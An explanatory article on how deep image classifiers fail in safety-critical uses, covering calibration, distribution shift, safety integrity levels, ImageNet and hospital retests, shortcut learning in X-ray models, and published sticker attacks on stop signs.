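# When deep vision models are reliable enough to rely on: judging deployments by how the models fail

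## What an image classifier does and what relying on it requires

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image, or part of one, to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist" or "healthy retina" and "diseased retina". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which run long series of simple calculations using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They became the dominant method in computer vision after 2012, when a network named AlexNet far outperformed all earlier methods on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, each labeled with an object it shows. Carmakers, hospitals, schools and railways now use or test such models where a wrong answer can injure someone. There the classifier is one part of a perception system, which also includes sensors and tracking and produces a description of the surroundings that other software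 acts on.

### From labelled images to an answer

Training begins with images that people have labelled. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes training as a search for parameters that make a "loss function" small. This function measures how wrong the model's answers are on the training images. The training software runs images through the network, computes the loss, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even zero loss would not guarantee correct answers on new images. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so the labelled images are the only specification of what the model should recognise.

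For each image the network produces one raw number per category. A standard last step, the softmax function, turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. With raw numbers z₁ to zₙ for n categories, the score of category k is

e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ)).

If the raw numbers are 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for lamp post, the scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the model answers "pedestrian" with a confidence score of 0.84. The usual loss for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the score on the correct label. That is 0.17 if the image shows a pedestrian and about 2.2 if it shows a cyclist, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

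The formula divides the whole score among the listed categories, whatever the picture shows. If the categories are pedestrian, cyclist and lamp post, a photograph of a horse still has its score divided among those three. The formula also doesn't ensure that a score of 0.84 means the model is right 84% of the time. Scores that match the model's accuracy in this way are called calibrated, and developers have to check calibration separately. The National Academies note that this takes fairly little data, provided the data closely resemble the images the model will process after deployment. With calibrated scores, a developer can set a threshold below which the model abstains, giving no answer and passing the case to a person or another system.

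An object detector also reports the location of each object it detects. People prepare its training data by drawing a box around each object in an image and labeling the box. The trained detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a category and a score. Its developers choose a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores lower. A higher threshold produces more misses, where the system fails to report an object that is present, while a lower one produces more false alarms, where it reports an object that is absent. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless every correct box scores higher than every incorrect one.

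Developers measure accuracy by holding back some of the labelled images during training and calculating the percentage that the finished model gets right. This percentage doesn't show which kinds of errors the model makes. If 50 of 1,000 test images contain a pedestrian, a program that always answers "nobody there" is 95% accurate but misses every pedestrian. The failure is visible in its sensitivity, the share of real positives that it finds, which is zero. Its specificity, the share of real negatives that it clears, is 100%. Test accuracy also describes only images like the ones in the test, which usually come from the same pool as the training images.

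### An opponent, a changed world, an omission

Some failures hardly show up in a test of that sort. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, though a person would still read it correctly. The National Academies reproduce a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet labels correctly at first, but labels "ostrich" after a change to the pixels too faint to see. Such changes are possible because an image consists of so many numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000, and an attacker who shifts each one very slightly in the direction that favours a wrong label can change the final score a lot.

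Distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train and test a model and those it receives in use. It can occur without an attacker. For example, a stop sign looks different in fog or under wet snow than it does on a clear day. A medical model that moves from a university hospital to one that treats mostly military veterans receives images from a different mix of patients. Researchers have measured losses in performance when retesting classifiers on new photographs and in new hospitals.

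A dataset gap is a kind of object, person or situation that the training data or the list of categories omits or barely covers. If a car's training images include no horse-drawn carts, its classifier will assign the first cart on the road to another category, perhaps "truck". The classifier often gives no warning that the object is unfamiliar because, as the National Academies explain, a network learns only the features it needs to tell its known categories apart. If a new object differs from the familiar ones in a respect that never varied in the training data, the network's internal description of it looks like that of a familiar object.

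The three causes call for different remedies. An opponent studies the defence and changes the attack, but Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that weather does not adapt to defeat an algorithm. When conditions change, developers can collect images from the new conditions or keep the model out of them. Omissions from the training images are probably the hardest of the three to notice because the test images tend to leave out the same things, so a model trained without images of wheelchair users can score 99% on a test that also has none.

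Real failures do not always fit neatly into one category. The National Academies count thin coverage of some conditions as a cause of distribution shift. They also describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for "bear". This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. The system misclassifies a dog in the snow, and one could fairly call this failure a gap in the data (too few dogs in snow) or a shift (more snow than in training). *Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications* (Bakhshi Germi, 2024) classifies faults more finely, by the stage at which they arise, from training through evaluation to use, and defines eight safety concerns.

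### Thirty-six errors an hour

Even without any of the three kinds of failure, a classifier that performs exactly as well in use as in its test still makes errors. If it is 99% accurate and gives one answer a second, it makes 3,600 × 0.01 = 36 errors an hour.

Engineers in functional safety, the field that covers emergency shutdowns and railway signals, work to much lower failure rates. They assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the limits for each level in IEC 61508, the general international standard. The last column below converts the hourly limit into an error rate for a classifier that answers once a second, assuming every error is dangerous.

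| Level | Function needed less than once a year: chance of failing when needed | Function in constant use: dangerous failures | Error rate that meets the hourly limit at one answer a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | below 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 360 million |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | below 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 3.6 billion |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 36 billion |
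| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 360 billion |

An error rate of 36 an hour is 36 million times the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. A model with a tenth as many errors, at 99.9% accuracy, still makes 3.6 an hour. In the second column, however, the same 99% classifier is at the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, provided the system needs its answer less than once a year. Whether a classifier is reliable enough therefore depends as much on how often the task requires an answer as on the classifier's accuracy.

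Lohn, at Georgetown University, made this comparison as early as 2020. At the time, the best ImageNet models ranked the right category first in somewhat under 90% of cases and among their top five guesses in more than 95%. Lohn calculated that a system processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even the loosest aviation level, about one failure in 1,000 hours, and that the loosest automotive level is a thousand times stricter. In Lohn's view, AI "is facing a reliability challenge" that comes before the testing difficulties people usually described.

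Lohn's paper also disputes the common charge that neural networks are brittle, working well up to some limit and then failing abruptly. Lohn blurred, darkened, brightened, speckled and partly covered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in ten ways and at ten strengths, and ran five standard networks on them. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though the curves differed by network and by type of damage, and many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. Lohn thought the decline was not so different from a human one but did not test people, so that comparison is a guess. A gradual decline also has a drawback, since it is harder to decide when to switch the model off if accuracy never drops sharply.

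The National Academies compare an ImageNet accuracy of 97.0% with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, a common baseline for safety-critical systems, and conclude that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap. Their comparison is looser than Lohn's because the 97.0% is a share of images, whereas the 10⁻⁹ in aviation standards is a rate per hour. The 97.0% is also a top-five accuracy from a 2019 paper, meaning that an answer counts as right if the true label is among the model's five best guesses. The classifier still falls short despite these differences, because the gap is far too wide for a change of units to close.

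Certification to a SIL depends on hardware design, software and working procedures as well as the failure rate, and Lundteigen writes that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI. The standard calls for an explicit specification, reviewable code and predictable behaviour, all of which are hard to achieve with a trained network. A 2024 ISO/IEC technical report outlines ways to use AI in safety functions, and work is under way to turn it into a formal standard.

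### Why the comparison is too simple

Errors tend to cluster, which the figure of 36 errors an hour doesn't show. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) examines TaxiNet, a network that estimates the heading of a taxiing aircraft from camera images. It was right on 91.25% of images in a bright dataset and 53.87% in a dark one. Its accuracy on a test set made up half of each would be about 73%, which doesn't reflect its accuracy in either condition.

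Because misses cluster, repeated checks add less protection than they would if misses were independent. Suppose a car fails to brake only if its classifier misses the same pedestrian three times in a row. If the misses were independent, a 1% miss rate would make the chance of this one in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But the dark coat and the poor light that caused the first miss are still there a second later, so the chance of three misses in a row may not be far below the chance of one. On the other hand, a run of 36 misses may amount to only one dangerous incident.

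Most errors also do no harm. A car that mistakes a van for a truck still brakes for it, and the standard limits only dangerous failures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this distinction when testing runtime monitors, programs that watch a perception system while it works. It scores them on whether they prevent hazardous misperceptions and ignore benign ones, since a monitor that reacted to every error would keep shutting down a system that works well enough. Excluding harmless errors narrows the gap between the classifier and the standard but does not close it. If only one error in a thousand were dangerous, the 99% classifier would still fail dangerously about every 28 hours.

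The rest has to come from other components. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in production, uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but they also make the explosion worse if it does, because the pressure is higher. A relief valve makes even a thin-walled tank safe. Higher model accuracy corresponds to the thicker walls, while radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can serve as the valve when the camera fails. Car engineers have formalised this idea. Lohn notes that two independent components at the second-lowest of the four automotive safety levels can together satisfy the highest. But two sensors that each miss one pedestrian in 100 together miss one in 10,000 only if their failures are unrelated, and fog can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time.

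The National Academies recommend building systems that reach the required failure rate even though the learned component cannot. In one finding, they also call for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the conditions of use. Both demands seem right. A backup can compensate for a known error rate, but nobody can tell how much backup a system needs in the dark if nobody has measured the model there.

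### What to ask before relying on a model

The question "Is this model reliable?" is therefore too vague to guide a decision. A usable version specifies the task, the operating domain, the consequences of an error, the fallback, and the evidence for reliability.

Car safety engineers already consider much of this when they grade a hazard from A to D, with D the strictest. They rate how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily someone could still control it. In the scheme as Lohn describes it, a life-threatening hazard in a common situation gets a D if a driver can hardly control it and a B if control is simple. If the situation is rare, the hazard gets a B even when a driver can hardly control it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) applies such ratings to neural networks in cars. It rates missed detections caused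 by a shift in the data as a high risk, even though the inputs that trigger them are rare. It also lists late answers as a separate hazard, because a driver has no time to override them.

The operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as place, weather, speed or camera type. Narrowing it is often the easiest way to make a model safer. For example, a company can run its cars only in a dry, sunny city. A person or an automated check must then detect when the conditions no longer hold. The National Academies give the example of a system for motorways by day in good weather, which could check its position by satellite and look for fog with a camera. The fog check is also a vision model and can make errors.

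A fallback is whatever takes over when the model abstains, fails or is overruled: a person, another sensor or a safe stop. How useful it is depends on the task. In a car with partial automation, the driver must stay ready to take control at any time. At a higher level of automation, the driver may look away but must respond to a request to take over. At higher levels still, no human has to step in as long as the car stays within the conditions it was designed for. Lohn observes that if a car without a steering wheel receives unfamiliar images, it cannot hand over to a sleeping passenger. It has to swerve or carry on. A clinic that reads retinal scans can have a doctor look at a doubtful one the next morning.

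*Safety* distinguishes a record of safe behaviour in the field from proof of a careful engineering process, and recommends both. According to the paper, the US Food and Drug Administration asks for offline tests of the model, a clinical trial of the whole product, and compliance with good engineering practice before new smart medical devices are approved. Test accuracy can supply only the offline part of this evidence. Field trials measure reliability in use more directly, but they are slow when the failures that matter are rare. Showing a rate of one failure in a million hours takes millions of hours of operation without a failure.

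## Classifiers retested on new photographs and in new hospitals

Researchers can measure how much a classifier's accuracy depends on its particular test by running the finished model on newly collected images. They have done this with ImageNet models since 2019, using some photographs that resemble the old test as closely as possible and others that deliberately differ from it. Medical researchers have done the same with X-rays from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training data. The scores from the early ImageNet retests no longer show what models can do, because newer models score much higher on the same images, but these retests are still the best evidence on how accuracy in one setting relates to accuracy in another.

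### A second ImageNet test

ImageNet's creators gathered candidate pictures for each category from image search engines and the photo site Flickr, then paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the object. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the procedure to build a new test, ImageNetV2, using Flickr pictures from about the same years and the original instructions. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who accepted it as an example of its category is its selection frequency. The team estimated the distribution of selection frequencies within each category of the old test and drew ten new pictures per category to match it, for a total of 10,000.

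Accuracy on the new pictures fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance couldn't explain this, since it moves a score on 10,000 pictures by only about one point. The newest models lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed. This was evidence against the idea that years of tuning against the same test pictures had raised scores without real progress, since the newest models should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures must be a little harder, despite the effort to match them to the old ones.

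They also built two other tests from the same pool of candidates. When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop in accuracy shrank to 3.2 points. When they took the ten most frequently selected pictures in each category, the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. All three tests contain correctly labelled pictures from the same website, but changing the selection rule alone moved average accuracy by 14 points. That is about the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks (then the standard design for vision) published after AlexNet.

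Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable a picture is. Suppose someone tries to find matches for trick coins that always land heads by flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,024 passes, but its next ten flips will average five heads. The Flickr pool contained many unclear pictures, so a candidate that scored 0.75 was more likely to have been scored too high than too low. ImageNet's creators had already filtered the original pictures, so the errors in their scores tended to be in the other direction, making them too low.

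Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture in both sets to 40 new workers. The old pictures had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. After correcting for the bias, the team attributed 8.1 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy to how the pictures were selected. They could not explain the remaining 3.6 points (±1.5).

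This correction explains most of the drop in accuracy, but it is less reassuring for anyone deploying a model, because nobody filters a car camera's images by how many people recognise what they show. If slightly less clear pictures lowered accuracy by eight points, a user whose images are slightly less clear than the test's should expect a similar loss.

### Odd angles, noise and fog

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately varied the pictures in *ObjectNet* (2019). They had online workers photograph objects at home, with random instructions on how to turn each object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. A chair might lie on its side on a bed. The 50,000 pictures cover 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet itself. ImageNet mostly shows objects from typical angles on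 typical backgrounds, and the models evidently depended on that.

Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that many of the pictures show cluttered scenes. For a model built to name one object, the test therefore mixed finding the object the photographer meant with recognising it. This is a fair objection to the size of the drop, but Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) note in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that Borji still found a substantial drop after allowing for problems with the labels.

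In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by digitally corrupting existing photographs. They used 15 kinds of corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. For each kind, they added up a model's error rates at the five strengths and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, so that AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used later network, averaged 76.7. It made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures (23.9% against 43.5%), but only about 23% fewer on average on corrupted ones. Its scores ranged from 57 for changes in brightness to 89 for the blur of frosted glass, with fog at 66, so a developer who needs a model to work in fog should look at the fog score rather than the average.

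### Accuracy on the line

For many kinds of shift, these drops vary predictably between models, which makes them easier to plan for. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and plotted each one's accuracy on its ordinary test against its accuracy on shifted images. On several pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. The figure was 98.4% for satellite photographs from later years and 99.0% for small pictures with artificial fog.

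The line is straightest on a stretched scale. An improvement from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, whereas one from 98% to 99% removes half of them, so equal steps in percentage points aren't equally hard. The probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, corrects for this. It converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve's area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale the relation is

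Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted images) = u × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the ordinary test) + v,

where u and v are fixed numbers for a given pair of tests.

Two models are enough to estimate the line roughly. On the probit scale, AlexNet's scores of 56.5% on the original test and 44.0% on the new one become 0.164 and −0.151, and the best model's 82.9% and 72.2% become 0.950 and 0.589. The line through these two points has slope u = 0.94 and intercept v = −0.305. A third network, ResNet-152, scored 78.3% on the original test, or 0.782 on the probit scale. The line gives 0.94 × 0.782 − 0.305 = 0.43, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 66.7% on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%. The line is also close for an older method that isn't a neural network, giving about 25% against a measured 24.1%.

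Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this could happen. Suppose every picture has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill level, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. If difficulties follow a bell curve in both tests, the probit-scaled accuracies must lie on a line. A harder new test moves the line down, and a new test with a wider mix of difficulties makes it flatter. They present the model as an illustration and don't claim it is the true cause.

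The line also gives a way to tell a robust model from one that is merely accurate. Taori and colleagues compare two imaginary models, one that drops from 80% to 75% and one that drops from 90% to 76%. The second is still ahead on the shifted images, but it loses far more. To separate the two qualities they define effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy the line predicts from the ordinary test.

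Ordinary models have a ρ near zero. For a model that scores 78.3% on ImageNet, the rough line above gives an expected score of 66.7% on ImageNetV2. If the model actually scored 70%, its ρ would be 70 − 66.7 = 3.3 points.

When Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, few had a ρ much above zero on new photographs. Models that withstood artificial noise and blur usually had no advantage on natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied collections was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but the best gains among accurate models on the photographic tests were only about 1 to 2 points. More data alone wasn't enough, since one network trained on 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23.

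A high ρ can also be misleading. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average ρ of 6.7 points on a test that took the worst frame from each short video clip. But their accuracy on those frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of comparable networks without that training. Their accuracy dropped only a little because it was lower to begin with.

### Where the line breaks

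Before using the line, a practitioner has to fit it with scores from at least a few models on images from the new setting, because the original test results can't be used to predict how low the line will be. For some shifts, the scores don't follow a line.

Miller and colleagues found such a case in microscope images of breast cancer tissue. The models had to decide whether a small patch contained tumour. The shifted test used images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained large when each model's results were averaged over ten training runs. A buyer comparing these models by their ordinary test scores would have learned almost nothing about how well they would do at the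 new hospital.

Their theory gives some idea of when to expect this. It treats images as points in a space with very many dimensions and a shift as a move in a random direction. A random direction is unlikely to line up with the features a given model depends on, so all models lose accuracy in proportion. The pattern disappears when an attacker who knows the model picks the direction that reduces its accuracy most. It also weakens when the new variation differs in statistical structure from the old. A line explained only 44% of the variation for plain random noise on small photographs, but 93% for noise with the same statistical structure as the photographs. Training on outside data can make a model more accurate than the line predicts, because those data may already contain the change.

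The relation can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on the ordinary test have lower accuracy under the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports this on satellite images and coloured digits. It happened when the training data combined many wrong labels with a shortcut and training continued until the model fitted the wrong labels too. With clean labels, or with training stopped early, higher ordinary accuracy again went with higher accuracy under the shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversals in several real datasets. They point out that a developer who keeps only the models with the best ordinary test scores will, in such cases, discard the ones that do best under the shift.

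### Models trained on the web

In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of web images and their captions, compared with about 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the categories, so it doesn't need training on the task's own pictures. Its accuracy held up far better on the shifted ImageNet test sets than that of ImageNet-trained models with similar scores on the original test set.

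Researchers disagree about what this gain means. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the candidate causes separately and ruled out the size of the training set, the use of language and the training method, which left the choice of training images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP did well because its training data contained pictures like those in the tests. It removed the training images closest to the test pictures and trained the model again. Accuracy barely fell, so near-copies of the test pictures can't explain the gain.

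Training data can also resemble a test without containing near-copies of its images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C* that large web collections are full of blur, noise and compression damage, so ImageNet-C no longer contains anything unfamiliar to a model trained on them. They designed six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and others cover it with shapes or stickers. Models and 19 student volunteers sorted the distorted pictures into 16 broad categories, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

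| Model or person | ImageNet, undamaged | LAION-C average |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, trained on large image collections | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained on the larger ImageNet | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| ViT-B/32, built on CLIP | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet only | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not given | 50.2% |
| Best volunteer | not given | 55.2% |
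| Average volunteer | not given | 47.0% |

Li and colleagues set the strongest distortions so high that people or a standard model could only guess, so the averages don't estimate accuracy in any real task, but the comparisons are more useful. The best model beat the best volunteer by 12 points on distortions it had probably not been trained on, which is hard to explain by familiarity. Two models with nearly the same ImageNet score differed by more than ten points. Familiarity still mattered a great deal. Training one CLIP-based model on pictures with these distortions raised its accuracy on the vertical lines from 51% to 94%. Both sides of the dispute therefore have a point, since varied training data produce some real robustness, but a model still does much better on the kinds of damage it has trained on.

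Some of the success came from clues a person would ignore. At the strongest setting, stickers covered about 92% of the object, and some models still named it, probably from bits of the background. This shortcut would fail for an object in an unusual place. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different pictures, which helps when a person checks the model's answers.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models from 2024 that accept both text and images. Newer models have replaced them, so their scores don't show what such models can do now. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and four open models on unshifted ImageNet pictures from 625 categories. They had people relabel the pictures, because 38% contained objects from more than one category and 4% contained none. With the new labels, GPT-4o's score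 rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and the open model Qwen3-VL's rose from 68.7% to 76.7%. The best specialised classifier stayed at about 90%. Some of the general-purpose models' apparent weakness therefore came from the old labels.

Other papers from 2026 report that unfamiliar images still lower accuracy. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, find that CLIP models lose much of their accuracy on natural-looking images designed to mislead them, and that versions hardened against attack can be more vulnerable to such images than the originals. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which image corruptions lowered the accuracy of vision-language models. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the ability to flag unfamiliar images improved with ImageNet accuracy until that reached about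 76%, then declined very slightly. A developer who plans to have a model abstain on unfamiliar images therefore has to test that ability separately, as with confidence scores in glare or fog.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In medicine, the people who use a model may be unable to see that it relies on a shortcut. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

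AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The two hospitals' different pneumonia rates explain how the first figure could be so high. A program could ignore the lungs and give every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. About 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. In a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 73% of the time, and the program ranks them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the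 same hospital and tie, which counts as half. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

A neural network can easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, because scanners and image processing differ between hospitals, as do the metal letters technicians place on the film to mark left and right. A network trained for this task identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the images. Training favours any feature that lowers the loss, so a pneumonia model is likely to learn to use the same differences.

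Zech and colleagues then varied the pneumonia rates to see whether this mattered. When they selected training images so that both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test. When they made the rate ten times higher at one hospital, the shortcut raised the model's score on its own test but not in Indiana. However, accuracy fell significantly in only three of their five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals.

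The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme version of this problem, because developers in a hurry often took X-rays of infected patients from one public collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. Anything that distinguished the collections therefore also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, rebuilt such models and used several techniques to find which parts of an image most affected the output. Text markers, image borders and the position of the patient's shoulders often mattered, and accuracy fell sharply at new hospitals. They also warn that a test at another hospital can miss the problem if staff there also use a particular marker or a portable scanner for the sickest patients, since the model can then use the same shortcut.

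A model can also do well on average at a hospital but badly for some groups of patients there. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis Bias of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms Applied to Chest Radiographs in Under-served Patient Populations*, measured how often models reported no finding for patients who had one. The models missed findings more often in groups with poorer access to care, and more often still in patients who belonged to two such groups, such as Hispanic women.

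Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential Sources of Dataset Bias Complicate Investigation of Underdiagnosis by Machine Learning Algorithms* that the test images came from the same collections as the training images and shared their faults. If the recorded diagnoses are less reliable for one group, a gap in the results may come from the records as well as from the model. This is a serious objection to the exact figures, but it doesn't make the models safer, because a developer with unreliable records can't show that there is no gap.

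Attempts to correct demographic bias have had mixed results. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (2024), Yang and colleagues confirmed that disease classifiers use traces of age, sex and race in the images. Correcting for this could close the gaps between groups on familiar data, but it often failed at new hospitals, where models that encoded less demographic information tended to stay fairer. Larger training sets haven't removed the problem. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), Yang and colleagues found that models trained on X-rays and their written reports missed disease in marginalised groups more often than radiologists did, with Black women among the worst affected.

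### Testing at the site of use

A hospital can avoid many of these surprises by running the model on its own recent images before anyone acts on its answers. How it picks the images affects the result, as ImageNetV2 showed. If staff leave out blurred or ambiguous X-rays, the measured accuracy will be too high. The safest sample is every image from a given period, with diagnoses that don't depend on the model.

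The number of sick patients limits how precisely such a test can measure sensitivity. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 patients with the disease. Finding that many takes about 400 X-rays at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate and nearly 14,000 at Indiana's. Indiana supplied only 3,807 images to Zech and colleagues, so about 38 showed pneumonia, and the AUC of 0.815 had an uncertainty range of 0.745 to 0.885. Each patient group checked separately needs its own 138 cases. Where the disease is rare, the hospital can add known positive cases from its archive to measure sensitivity, as long as it estimates false alarms from the ordinary stream of patients.

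A hospital should also check how well a rule would score if it ignored signs of the disease and used only, for example, the department or the type of scanner. If that rule scores 0.86, a model's 0.93 is much less impressive than it sounds. Comparing results within one department and one scanner type removes much of the advantage a model can get from this information. A new scanner or a change in image processing is a reason to repeat the test, even if the model hasn't changed. A good local result shows only that the model is accurate at that hospital, and clinical trials are needed to find out whether patients benefit.

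## Altered traffic signs

An attacker can look for whichever change harms a model most, so a classifier's accuracy on new photographs or at a new hospital is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. Researchers have often studied such attacks on traffic signs, because signs are unguarded and many cars now read them with a camera. In the early experiments, researchers attacked classifiers they had built themselves. Another team later tried published attacks on cars sold to the public, and most of the attacks failed.

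### Small changes, different answers

Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the category that a classifier assigns to it. If f(x) is correct, the altered image x + δ is an adversarial example when

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

Here δ is the list of changes, one for each number in the image, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is a limit small enough that a person would still see the same thing. Researchers mostly measure size with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and its usual limit for ImageNet pictures is 4/255, or four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ², so a limit on it allows a large change in a few places or a tiny one everywhere.

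Small, deliberate changes to an image can fool a model partly because the image contains so many numbers. Suppose a model computed its score as a weighted sum of a photograph's 150,528 numbers, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. The effects of random noise would mostly cancel out, but an attacker's shifts of the same size would all push the score the same way. Their total effect would be about √150,528, or 388, times the typical effect of the noise. A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but it behaves much like one for very small changes to a single image. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

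Training also contributes, because a model can learn faint patterns that people don't notice but that also appear in ordinary test images. A model can therefore reach high test accuracy without learning robust features, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) points out. Networks trained on similar images probably learn similar patterns, which would explain why an image made to fool one network often fools another. This effect, called transfer, matters for cars because an attacker usually can't inspect their software.

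### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. Their classifier, which distinguished 17 kinds of US sign and was 91% accurate on its ordinary test, classified the stickered sign as "speed limit 45" in all 15 positions. The team then filmed the sign with a phone in a car approaching at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame. The classifier made the same error in 84.8% of those frames, although it had classified an unaltered sign correctly in every frame. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, classified the stickered sign as "speed limit 80" in 12 of the 15 positions and 87.5% of the frames.

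Abstention would have helped only a little. A minimum confidence score of 0.5 would have rejected 4 of the first classifier's 15 wrong answers but none of the second's 12, most of which scored above 0.85.

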